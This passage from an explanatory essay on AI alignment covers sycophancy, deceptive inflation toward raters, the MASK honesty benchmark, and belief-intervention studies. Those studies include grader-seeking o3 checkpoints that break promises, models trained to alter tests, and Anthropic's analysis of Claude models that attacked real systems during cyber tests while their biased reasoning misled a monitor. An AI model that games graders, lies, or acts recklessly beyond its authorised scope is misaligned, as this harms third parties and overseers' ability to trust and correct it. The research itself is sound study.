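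Human ratings may be a weaker cause of sycophancy than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human choices between answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer was 10.6 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreeing with true statements. But when users made mistaken moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters, who came from five countries, favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3.

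The two studies are compatible. A reward model could favour agreement on a third of the questions that contain a false belief even if people's preference for agreement is small across all conversations. Training can also amplify a small preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on people's choices, so their study does not measure how much sycophancy such training would cause.

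Developers also use AI judges to rate answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 attractive values, such as empathy, that seemed likely to encourage agreement, and had Claude write criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some on these criteria and some on criteria for the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained on the attractive values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap was small but had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. Training on randomly chosen values increased wrong agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

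The largest effect came from telling a model about the user, with no further training. A one-paragraph profile placed just before the question increased wrongful agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Because a profile is rarely evidence about whether the user's claim is true, the increase looks more like deference than a change of belief. The users were invented, though, so the figures do not show how often models wrongly agree with people in ordinary conversations.

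### Raters who cannot see what happened

Raters can also reward the wrong behaviour even when they want the right things and don't care about being flattered. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it, and the raters approved of these attempts.

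*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies the same problem with an AI assistant that installs software and a rater who sees only a log. This simplified version uses invented numbers. An installation succeeds half the time, and success is worth 10 to the rater. A failure with a visible error message is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because nobody knows to fix it. Skipping the installation is worth 0. The log reports every success, but it is empty if the assistant skipped the installation or hid an error.

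The rater trusts the assistant and thinks the chance that an empty log means a hidden failure is only 0.1. An empty log therefore seems worth 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6 to the rater.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2 | 4.7 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on this rater's feedback teaches the assistant to hide errors. The rater's goals are right, and the only problem is a false belief about empty logs. That belief may have been reasonable before training, but once the assistant always tries to install the software and always hides errors, every empty log means a failure. Training would stop rewarding hidden errors only if the rater thought an empty log had more than a two-thirds chance of meaning a hidden failure.

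Lang and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which the same events always look the same to the rater. If the behaviour that looks best to the rater is not truly the best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best, then the one that looks best must involve "deceptive inflation", "overjustification" or both, compared with the truly best one. Deceptive inflation means looking better by making the rater overestimate the results more, as the assistant does when it hides errors. Overjustification means getting a worse result but making the rater underestimate it less. A doctoral student does this by spending a whole weekly meeting on the details of last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Neither definition requires intention, so a system could meet the definition of deceptive inflation without any beliefs about the rater.

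If developers knew what a rater believed, they could allow for it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes treating each rating as a judgement of what the rater thinks happened. Approval of the robot hand would then count in favour of grasping the ball, even though the hand had not grasped it. Like the method for inferring Alice's preference from her trips for coffee, this separates what a person wants from what they believe is happening.

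Knowing the rater's beliefs is not always enough. Let H be the value of a hidden failure and K the value of skipping the installation. The rating of an empty log gives the developer one equation:

0.1 × H + 0.9 × K = −0.6

The true values, H = −6 and K = 0, fit this equation. But so do H = 3 and K = −1, and an assistant trained on the second pair would still hide errors. The developer could find K by giving the rater a log that plainly shows the assistant skipped the installation, then work out H. More generally, the paper proves that the ambiguity disappears if the raters' beliefs about what they are shown cover all combinations of features that can occur.

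Lang and colleagues tried accounting for the rater's beliefs in four versions of the software task, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. This produced the best behaviour in three versions, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors because the feedback left the values ambiguous. Real raters' beliefs are much harder to specify. The later paper suggests using large AI models to represent them but does not test this.

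### What a model believes and what it says

A model that agrees with a mistaken user may have come to share the user's false belief, or it may still believe the truth. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases by scoring honesty and accuracy separately. A model is accurate if its belief matches the facts, and honest if its statement matches its belief. If it wrongly believes that a bridge is safe and says so, it is honest but inaccurate. If it instead says under pressure that the bridge is unsafe, MASK counts the statement as a lie, even though it is true.

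The test has three steps:

1. Give the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking for a press statement that would be more persuasive if it included a falsehood.
2. Ask about the same fact in a neutral way, three times. If the answers are inconsistent, record that the model has no belief.
3. Have an AI judge identify the claim in each response, and compare the claims.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples in early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Evasive answers did not count as lies. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures are now useful mainly for illustrating the method. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (rank correlation −0.60).

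Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claim to present new evidence, because these might change what the model believes. Tests of sycophancy often lack this safeguard. When a user says "I think the answer is X", a model that agrees may be flattering the user or treating the remark as evidence.

A lie on MASK also does not reveal the model's goal. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure. In one, the model privately receives facts and encouragement to give the user a false account. In another, it has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A model that goes along with either may just be following instructions.

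MASK measures a belief by the answers a model gives consistently when nobody is pressuring it. But those answers are also outputs that feedback training shapes. If training had taught a model to give the approved answer with or without pressure, its answers would match and MASK would score it as honest, even if something else inside the model pointed to a different answer.

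## Changing a model's beliefs to test its goals

In a belief intervention, a researcher changes what an agent believes, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether its behaviour changes. If a false belief alone caused the behaviour, correcting the belief should end it. For example, an AI system might be about to delete an old database that people still use. Showing it the access logs would stop it if its only mistake was believing that nobody used the database, but not if it gave almost no weight to the harm.

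A system that stops once it learns that the database is in use may still care less about the harm than the person does. If deletion saves 10 and the person counts the harm as a loss of 100, a system that counts it as a loss of only 25 will also stop, because the harm still outweighs the saving. Carrying on is better evidence of a wrong goal, but only if the system has really accepted the new fact and has no other false belief that would explain its conduct, such as thinking that the person approved the deletion.

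It is also hard to change just one of a language model's beliefs. A note in the prompt about the access logs may convince the model that the database is in use, or that somebody is testing the model.

### Serving the developers or serving the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program, scores a model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both kinds of model act alike, so researchers cannot tell them apart by their behaviour. The agent that ran past the coin posed the same problem while the coin was always next to the wall. Researchers could test that agent by moving the coin,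 but to test for reward-seeking they have to change the model's belief about what the grader rewards.

The easiest way to change a model's belief about what a grader prefers would be to state the preference in the prompt. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, had two reasons not to rely on this. The beliefs they wanted to test were false and often implausible, such as that OpenAI's leaders insist on a particular kind of loop in computer code, so a model might not believe them. A capable model might also recognise the test. In one trial with prompts, a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that, so its answer looked like loyalty to users when it was meant to please the graders.

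They therefore changed the belief through training:

1. Describe a world in which the grader rewards one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leaders, wants the opposite.
2. Have a language model turn each side of this description into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on all of these documents.
4. Fine-tune a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
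5. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The documents describe only what each party prefers. They never show an AI model acting on those preferences, because the copies might then simply imitate that behavior.

Each copy has to learn about both parties' preferences because of a problem the researchers call belief transfer. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leaders learned that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leaders must want to follow EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose actual goal was to help users might infer that users like whatever the grader rewards. Documents that give the two parties conflicting preferences block that inference.

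Let *f* be some feature of the model's output, such as the use of double quotation marks, and let R be the share of outputs that have it. The measure is

gap = R(grader rewards *f*, developers want the alternative) − R(grader rewards the alternative, developers want *f*)

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader, and a negative gap means it tends to side with the developers. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero.

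### Models with known targets

To test the new measure on cases where the answer is known, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. They then measured the gap on three coding-style choices where neither option is better.

On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three versions. For example, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader by 81 percentage points when the documents set the grader against users. On three other sets of tasks, the method still identified the right target for the versions that served the grader and the leaders, but the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader.

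Højmark and colleagues blame that version rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the training to please users had worked least well. The user-pleasing version had still moved towards users compared with the original. This explanation is plausible, but it means a positive gap is not enough to show that a model mainly serves the grader. Comparing versions of one model is safer, because if one party's documents happen to be more convincing than the other's, this should affect both versions.

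### A promise that depended on the grader

The researchers next examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints were not the o3 released to the public. As training progressed, the models increasingly followed the grader's coding style over the style that users or OpenAI's leaders preferred or that a fictional EU law required. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the models' tendency to follow one over the other changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

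A preference for one kind of quotation mark does no harm, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In this test, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint made the promise and broke it:

| | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing | Gap |
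|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the preferences changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. A model that served OpenAI's leaders would have shown the opposite pattern. The gap was also much larger in the late checkpoint in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify a safety report.

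In one run that the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leaders treat a broken commitment as a failure. It then worked out that the grader would fail an unfinished task, made the promise and broke it. In that run, at least, it was right about what the leaders wanted.

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing did not make it more dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because all of them drew attention to honesty. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded than that a new belief could make it lie.

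Models that have learned to cheat should favour the grader even more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks that they could pass by altering the tests. On the choice between two ways of building a list, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. The documents did not mention altering tests, so the increase suggests that the models had learned to satisfy graders in general as well as to alter tests. Kimi's result is harder to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leaders, and another company makes Kimi.

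### What the gap leaves open

A model can weigh two preferences only if it remembers both. In another of the published examples, the late o3 checkpoint recalled which quotation marks the grader rewarded but not which ones the leaders wanted, so its choice is poor evidence that it would knowingly defy the leaders. The researchers considered several other explanations for the increase over training, including better recall in later checkpoints, and found none adequate. But a small gap in a new model could mean either that it does not seek reward or that the documents did not work.

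They list several other limits:

- The tasks were mostly short and simple, and the evidence of an increase comes from one training run.
- Fine-tuning creates a new model. Conclusions about the original assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs, which the researchers did not check across a wide range of other tasks.
- Future models may notice that somebody has implanted a belief, and hide how they would normally act on it.

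Even a perfect measurement of the gap would show only whose preferences a model follows, not its final goal. One model might seek the grader's approval as an end in itself, and another might seek it only to avoid being retrained. They behave alike while the grader has power over them, but the second has no reason to please a grader that has lost its power.

Højmark and colleagues also warn that developers may change a model's beliefs when they mean to change its goals. Suppose developers catch a model breaking promises and penalise it. The model may come to care about keeping promises, or it may learn only that graders penalise broken ones. It would behave the same way in training in both cases, but in the second the improvement would last only where the model expected a grader to check.

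The late o3 checkpoint shows what that second case could look like. The copy that broke its promise 9% of the time would have seemed much more trustworthy than the copy that broke it 87% of the time, even though both came from the same model and the main difference in what they had learned was which party wanted what. The researchers also cite preliminary evidence from 2025, when many of them found that safety training carried over less well to new situations if the model was more aware of its graders during training.

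### Real systems in a simulated test

Researchers planted the beliefs in these experiments. A harder case arose by accident in 2026, when four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be simulations without internet access.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the first three incidents mainly to a false belief. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open, so the models took real systems for part of the exercise. The company found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It added that one of the models, Mythos 5, had gone to lengths that fell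 short of ideal behaviour regardless of what it believed.

Anthropic's view had changed by the end of August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it still held that the test set-up had contributed, but also blamed the models' reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had not yet determined whether the models had realized they were on the real internet, or had knowingly ignored the signs.

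Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to complete its task even though this could cause harm. The company conceded that in July it had made overly strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It still found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything.

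Most of the new evidence came from belief interventions. The researchers went back to a chosen point in the record of an incident, edited what the model had just seen or written, and ran the model again many times from there:

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | Mentions that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but out-of-scope actions stayed near 45% |
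| Mythos 5 | An unambiguous statement that a system was on the public internet | The model never continued by its original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was long established | Actions against the company's system fell only from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Actions fell to 23%, and nearly all of those only read information |
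| Research model | A statement, inserted into its own reasoning, that the target was real | The model backed off in every run, compared with 14% after a neutral insertion |

### Why Mythos 5 carried on

If a false belief fully explained Mythos 5's conduct, making the model doubt that belief should have made it more cautious. In the first row of the table, the model expressed far more doubt but acted just as before. In one run from that row, it wrote that the system looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

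Someone defending the July explanation could reply that the new evidence never convinced the model. The model mentioned in 88% of runs that the systems might be real, but it could still have assigned this a low probability. When the researchers gave it a statement that left no room for doubt, it abandoned its original route every time.

Even so, most people would stop and check if they thought there was a small chance they were seriously harming a stranger. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. In 56% of the cases where the model admitted some chance of harm and was asked the same question, it fell back on saying that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7% of them.

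The researchers also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real. They showed fresh copies of the model each output from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made this judgement for only 1% of its actions.

This comparison does not prove bias by itself, because the model in the incident had a reason to expect a simulation. Suppose a real system is four times as likely as a simulated one to produce a particular output. A copy that starts with even odds should put the probability of a real system at 80% after seeing that output. A model that trusts its testers may start at 1%, and the same output should raise that only to about 4%.

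But five independent outputs of that kind would raise the 1% to about 91%. The outputs in the incident were not independent, because a good simulation would look realistic throughout, so the increase should have been smaller. Still, Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, and its doubts that it was in a simulation mostly shrank when they should have grown with the evidence. When asked soon after it settled on its plan, it usually acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems, but by the time it did the most harm, it almost never acknowledged this.

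Another experiment suggests that part of the problem was the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 immediately before its next action which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time, but when they gave the same reminder three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. This is a third kind of explanation, in which the model has the relevant fact and doesn't want the harm, but the fact loses its influence over what the model does.

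Mythos 5 also may not have believed its own account. It admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note, although the rate rose only from 13% to 27%. In 19% of the actions for which its reasoning referred to a simulation, tools that translate a model's internal activity into words found signs that the model took the environment to be real. But these tools can produce made-up details, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

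### A mistake about permission and a lucky stop

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was taking part. When asked at various points, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system.

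The model already believed the company was real, so interventions that added evidence of this made almost no difference. Evidence that it lacked permission made a large difference, and a direct note from the operator forbidding access stopped the behavior completely. Of the models in the table, Opus 4.7 comes closest to an honest mistake, though a careless one. In re-runs of key moments, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

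In July, Anthropic took some encouragement from the third model, an internal research model that had stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real. Later experiments suggest this was partly luck. When the researchers re-ran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If a model that carries on once tends to keep carrying on, it might never stop. The researchers do not know which possibility is closer to the truth.

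The research model did act on its belief about whether the target was real. It always backed off when its reasoning included a statement that the target was real, and never did when its reasoning included a statement that everything was simulated. It had more trouble reaching the right belief. When it deliberated about whether its surroundings were real, it interpreted 31% of the evidence as suggesting they were, compared with 66% for a separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece.

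### How far to trust the results

All the interventions have limitations. The researchers could not perfectly recreate the original test environments, and another Claude model simulated the outside systems in the longer re-runs. The re-runs also started partway through an incident, so the model could see its own earlier misconduct and may have been more likely to continue it. AI judges classified most of the results. The company therefore has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. Question wording also affected the models' answers about their beliefs.

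The inserted statements may have changed more than the model's beliefs. Telling a model plainly that a system is on the public internet could also suggest that somebody is watching or that the model should stop. A sentence inserted into its own reasoning could also work partly as an instruction. The research model's 100% result is therefore strong evidence that the statement stopped it, but weaker evidence that a sincere belief would have done the same.

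Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and about how much weight to give a model's explanation of its reasoning. The company was also investigating its own products. It signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate eight-week investigation that could be extended. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published the results.

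METR has since published two other reviews of Anthropic's work, which readers could mistake for that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied only on the company's internal risk report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published in November, covered the risks of AI systems doing AI research. The fullest account of why the Claude models behaved as they did is therefore still Anthropic's own.

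### Can a false belief be part of a bad goal?

If Mythos 5 sincerely believed that it was in a simulation, its judgement differed greatly from what its testers would have considered true, whatever caused the belief. Whether there was also goal misalignment depends on that cause.

The cause could have been an innocent habit. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model might learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. That would be only a flaw in its beliefs. But such a general habit should also have affected the fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged most of the outputs to be real. The habit may still have contributed, since the copies had not been told to expect a simulation.

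Alternatively, the task itself may have distorted the model's belief. The model needed its surroundings to be simulated in order to continue, so it may have interpreted the evidence as showing that they were. In that case, both descriptions apply, because the model was wrong about the facts and its error came from giving finishing the task more weight than its testers would have wanted. Google DeepMind classifies the similar case of its share-trading system as misalignment.

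An intent-aligned system can be badly mistaken, but it would try to find out whether it was hurting anyone. An agent that cares less about a harm has less reason to look for it, as in the earlier example of a paid check on the database. After Mythos 5 reached the real internet, it never systematically tested whether the internet was real. The research model wrote at length about the question and ran tests before reaching the wrong answer. Its reasoning was biased too, but its effort to find out suggests that the answer mattered more to it than to Mythos 5.

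Biased reasoning is therefore a hard case for belief interventions. The research model stopped when the researchers gave it the true belief, but this doesn't show that a false belief was its only problem. Outside the experiment, nobody inserts the true belief, and the model's own reasoning tends to lead it away from the truth. An investigator also needs to know how a model's beliefs change when it has something to gain from holding them.

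One way to test whether a model's task is shaping its beliefs is to keep the evidence the same and change the incentive. Anthropic partly did this by giving the research model a way to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When its original target had just shut down, the model took this option within four turns in every run. Later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns in 40% of runs. Having no way to end the task seems to have been part of why it kept going. A more direct test would let a model finish its task only if its surroundings were real. If it then concluded from the same evidence that they were real, the task would be shaping its beliefs.

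A biased belief can also mislead whoever is checking the model. One of the company's AI monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Anthropic found no single cause of the bias, but training seems to affect it. The company trained the final version of Mythos 5 without some exercises that teach a model to accept failure, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

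Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. Their remaining misconduct might therefore come from biased reasoning or from correctly recognising a test.

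The same doubt applies to models' good behaviour. After a separate incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, both the institute and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know someone is evaluating them. If newer models behave better because they recognise evaluations, their beliefs about when someone is checking may have changed while their goals stayed the same.

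## Which disagreements evidence can settle

In a belief intervention, researchers give a model a new fact to find out why it acts as it does. People more often share facts to end a disagreement, expecting that anyone who sees the same evidence will reach the same view. Researchers in science communication call this expectation the "deficit model", because it attributes disagreement to a lack of information.

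Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested whether telling people about the consensus changes their views. Some of the 10,527 participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Their estimates of the scientific consensus became more accurate by 0.47 standard deviations, which puts the average reader at about the 68th percentile of the control group. Their own beliefs about climate change moved by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and the message had no direct effect on support for public action. Support for a policy also depends on what people want, which the message did not address. The participants came from online convenience samples and 68% had a degree, so the effects may differ in the wider public.

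### Aumann's theorem

Under ideal conditions, the deficit model is provably right about beliefs. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it starts with, and its posterior for a claim is the probability it assigns to that claim after seeing evidence. Something is common knowledge between two agents if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two agents have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if the agents have seen different evidence.

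The proof starts with the set of possibilities that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. The first person's evidence divides this set into groups, and that person's posterior for the claim must be the same number, q₁, in every group, or it would not be common knowledge. The claim's probability over the whole set is an average of its probabilities in the groups, so it is also q₁. The same reasoning for the second person gives q₂. Both numbers are the probability of the same claim over the same set, calculated from the same prior, so q₁ = q₂.

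In Aumann's example, two people think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann's example of this can be put as a card game. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben each judge how likely it is to be the 1 or the 4. Ann learns whether the card is in the lower pair or the upper pair, and Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Ann's probability is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability. But Ben does not know whether Ann has worked out his, because for all he knows the card is the 3, in which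 case she could not tell whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

Ann and Ben reach agreement by announcing their probabilities. Ben announces 1/3, which rules out the 4 for everyone. Ann then announces 1/2. She would have announced 0 if the card were the 3, so Ben can rule out the 3 as well, and he moves to 1/2.

When two agents represent a subject differently, the common prior is usually the premise that fails. A prior includes both the initial probability of the disputed claim and how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true or false. Two people who disagree about whether a source is honest therefore have different priors, even if both initially give the claim a probability of 0.5. The theorem also assumes that both agents have the same list of possibilities, but the child who has no concept of volume has a different list from the adult.

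The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, which seems to count against Harsanyi's argument, but that biased reasoning could also explain their disagreement. Harsanyi's argument is harder to apply to a person and an AI system because the system's starting assumptions come partly from its design and training method.

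Exchanging probabilities also requires honest reports, and a model that has learned to agree with people may hide its disagreement, so the exchange never starts. The theorem also doesn't include utilities, so two parties can agree on a probability and still disagree about what to do, as with AI C, where agreeing on the probability exposed the conflict.

### How the same evidence can push people apart

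Suppose that two people assign 0.5 to a claim, and a source then asserts it. The first person thinks the source would assert the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The second person reverses these numbers. Bayes' rule tells each of them to multiply their odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false:

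new odds = P(assertion | true) / P(assertion | false) × old odds

For the first person the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and for the second it is 1/4. The table adds a second assertion, which both people treat as independent of the first:

| | Before | After one assertion | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the source | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| Distrusts the source | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Divergence | 0 | 0.6 | 0.88 |

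Neither side has made an error in reasoning, and more assertions would increase their disagreement. Oktar and colleagues use a similar example about climate change to argue that polarisation can be rational when representations are misaligned.

In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) treat reversed likelihoods as the easy case and show that polarisation can also be rational when people agree on how the evidence works but differ about some third fact. For example, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

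Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deters crime and another suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups became surer of their original view. This can be rational, though psychologists have often cited it as plain irrationality. Suppose each group thinks that most experts disagree with it and that biased experts sometimes get the results they expect. A supporter can then attribute the study that found no deterrence to bias and accept the other as real evidence. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose, a supporter who starts with a 0.8 probability that the death penalty deters crime should move to about 0.88, and an opponent who starts at 0.2 should move to about 0.12. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the people in the experiment reasoned this way, only that the data don't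 rule it out.

Their own experiment controlled what people believed beforehand. They showed 417 people a chart of how common four diseases were, then two contradictory test results. In one condition, one result pointed to the most common disease and the other to the rarest, so the best response was to dismiss the result for the rarest and become more confident. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% in a control condition. Without that question, the most common response was to become less confident. People's responses therefore shift toward the mathematically correct one, but many people still do not give it.

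The same analysis can apply to real political disagreement. *Rational Irrationality* (Cook and Lewandowsky, 2016) reports an experiment in which Australians and Americans were told about the scientific consensus on climate change. In Australia, the information partly offset the influence of political outlook. In the United States, acceptance of human-caused warming fell among strong supporters of unregulated free markets. The paper used a statistical model to attribute the fall to active distrust of climate scientists among a small number of conservatives. Someone who expects scientists to agree whether or not warming is real learns little about the climate from hearing that they agree.

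The much larger 27-country study found no such backfire. Its messages worked better on people who trusted climate scientists less and on those further to the right, partly because these people had more to correct. So polarisation is possible, but it doesn't always happen when people distrust a source.

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, raises a deeper problem for these explanations, which is that people can often predict how their choices will shift their opinions. In standard Bayesian theory, a person's present opinion must equal the average of the opinions they expect to hold later. The trusting person in the table gives the source a 0.5 chance of asserting the claim. They will move to 0.8 if it does and drop to 0.2 if it doesn't. The average is 0.5, and they cannot predict which way they will move. The table therefore shows how two reasonable people can end up far apart, but it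 doesn't explain why people can so often predict this. Dorst thinks that predictable polarisation can be rational too, but only on a theory that gives up some standard assumptions.

### Evidence that can tell two models apart

More data does not help settle a disagreement if both sides considered it equally likely. For example, the stars look the same size to the naked eye all year. This could be because they are always equally far away, as in an Earth-centred model, or because they are so distant that the Earth's orbit makes no visible difference, as in a sun-centred model. Both models give the observation the same probability, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and repeating it for centuries would not change anyone's odds.

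Evidence can only separate models that somebody has thought to compare. In the old Earth-centred model, Venus stays roughly between the Earth and the sun, so it should never appear nearly full. If Venus goes round the sun, it should show a complete set of phases like the moon's. Observations through a telescope confirmed that it does. This did not prove that the Earth moves, because the astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed a model that predicted the same phases, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the Earth.

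The two people who disagree about a source need evidence about the source itself. Suppose each admits a one in ten chance that the other is right about it. They then check ten of its past claims, on matters that both can verify, and find eight true and two false. This record is 4⁸/4² = 4,096 times more likely if the source is reliable than if it tends to say the opposite of the truth. The sceptic's odds that it is reliable go from 9 to 1 against to about 455 to 1 in favour. From then on, the source's assertions will move both people in the same direction. If the sceptic had given reliability a probability of zero, no record could have changed that.

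Oktar and colleagues make the same point about vaccines. More data on their benefits may not persuade someone who thinks science is corrupt, but evidence that science is relatively unbiased may help. With an AI system, the first step is likewise to find out which assumption the dispute depends on. A system that counts only human logins as use will not change its answer when given a longer list of logins, but it might if given an explanation of why automatic jobs count too.

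### Would conflicts of value disappear if everyone knew the facts?

Some writers on AI expect that people who knew enough and reasoned well enough would largely agree about what to do. The best-known such proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI system should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. This hope has some basis, since people want many things only as a means to something else, and new facts can change those wants quickly. Two residents who both want cleaner air may disagree about a road charge until a trial shows whether it reduces pollution.

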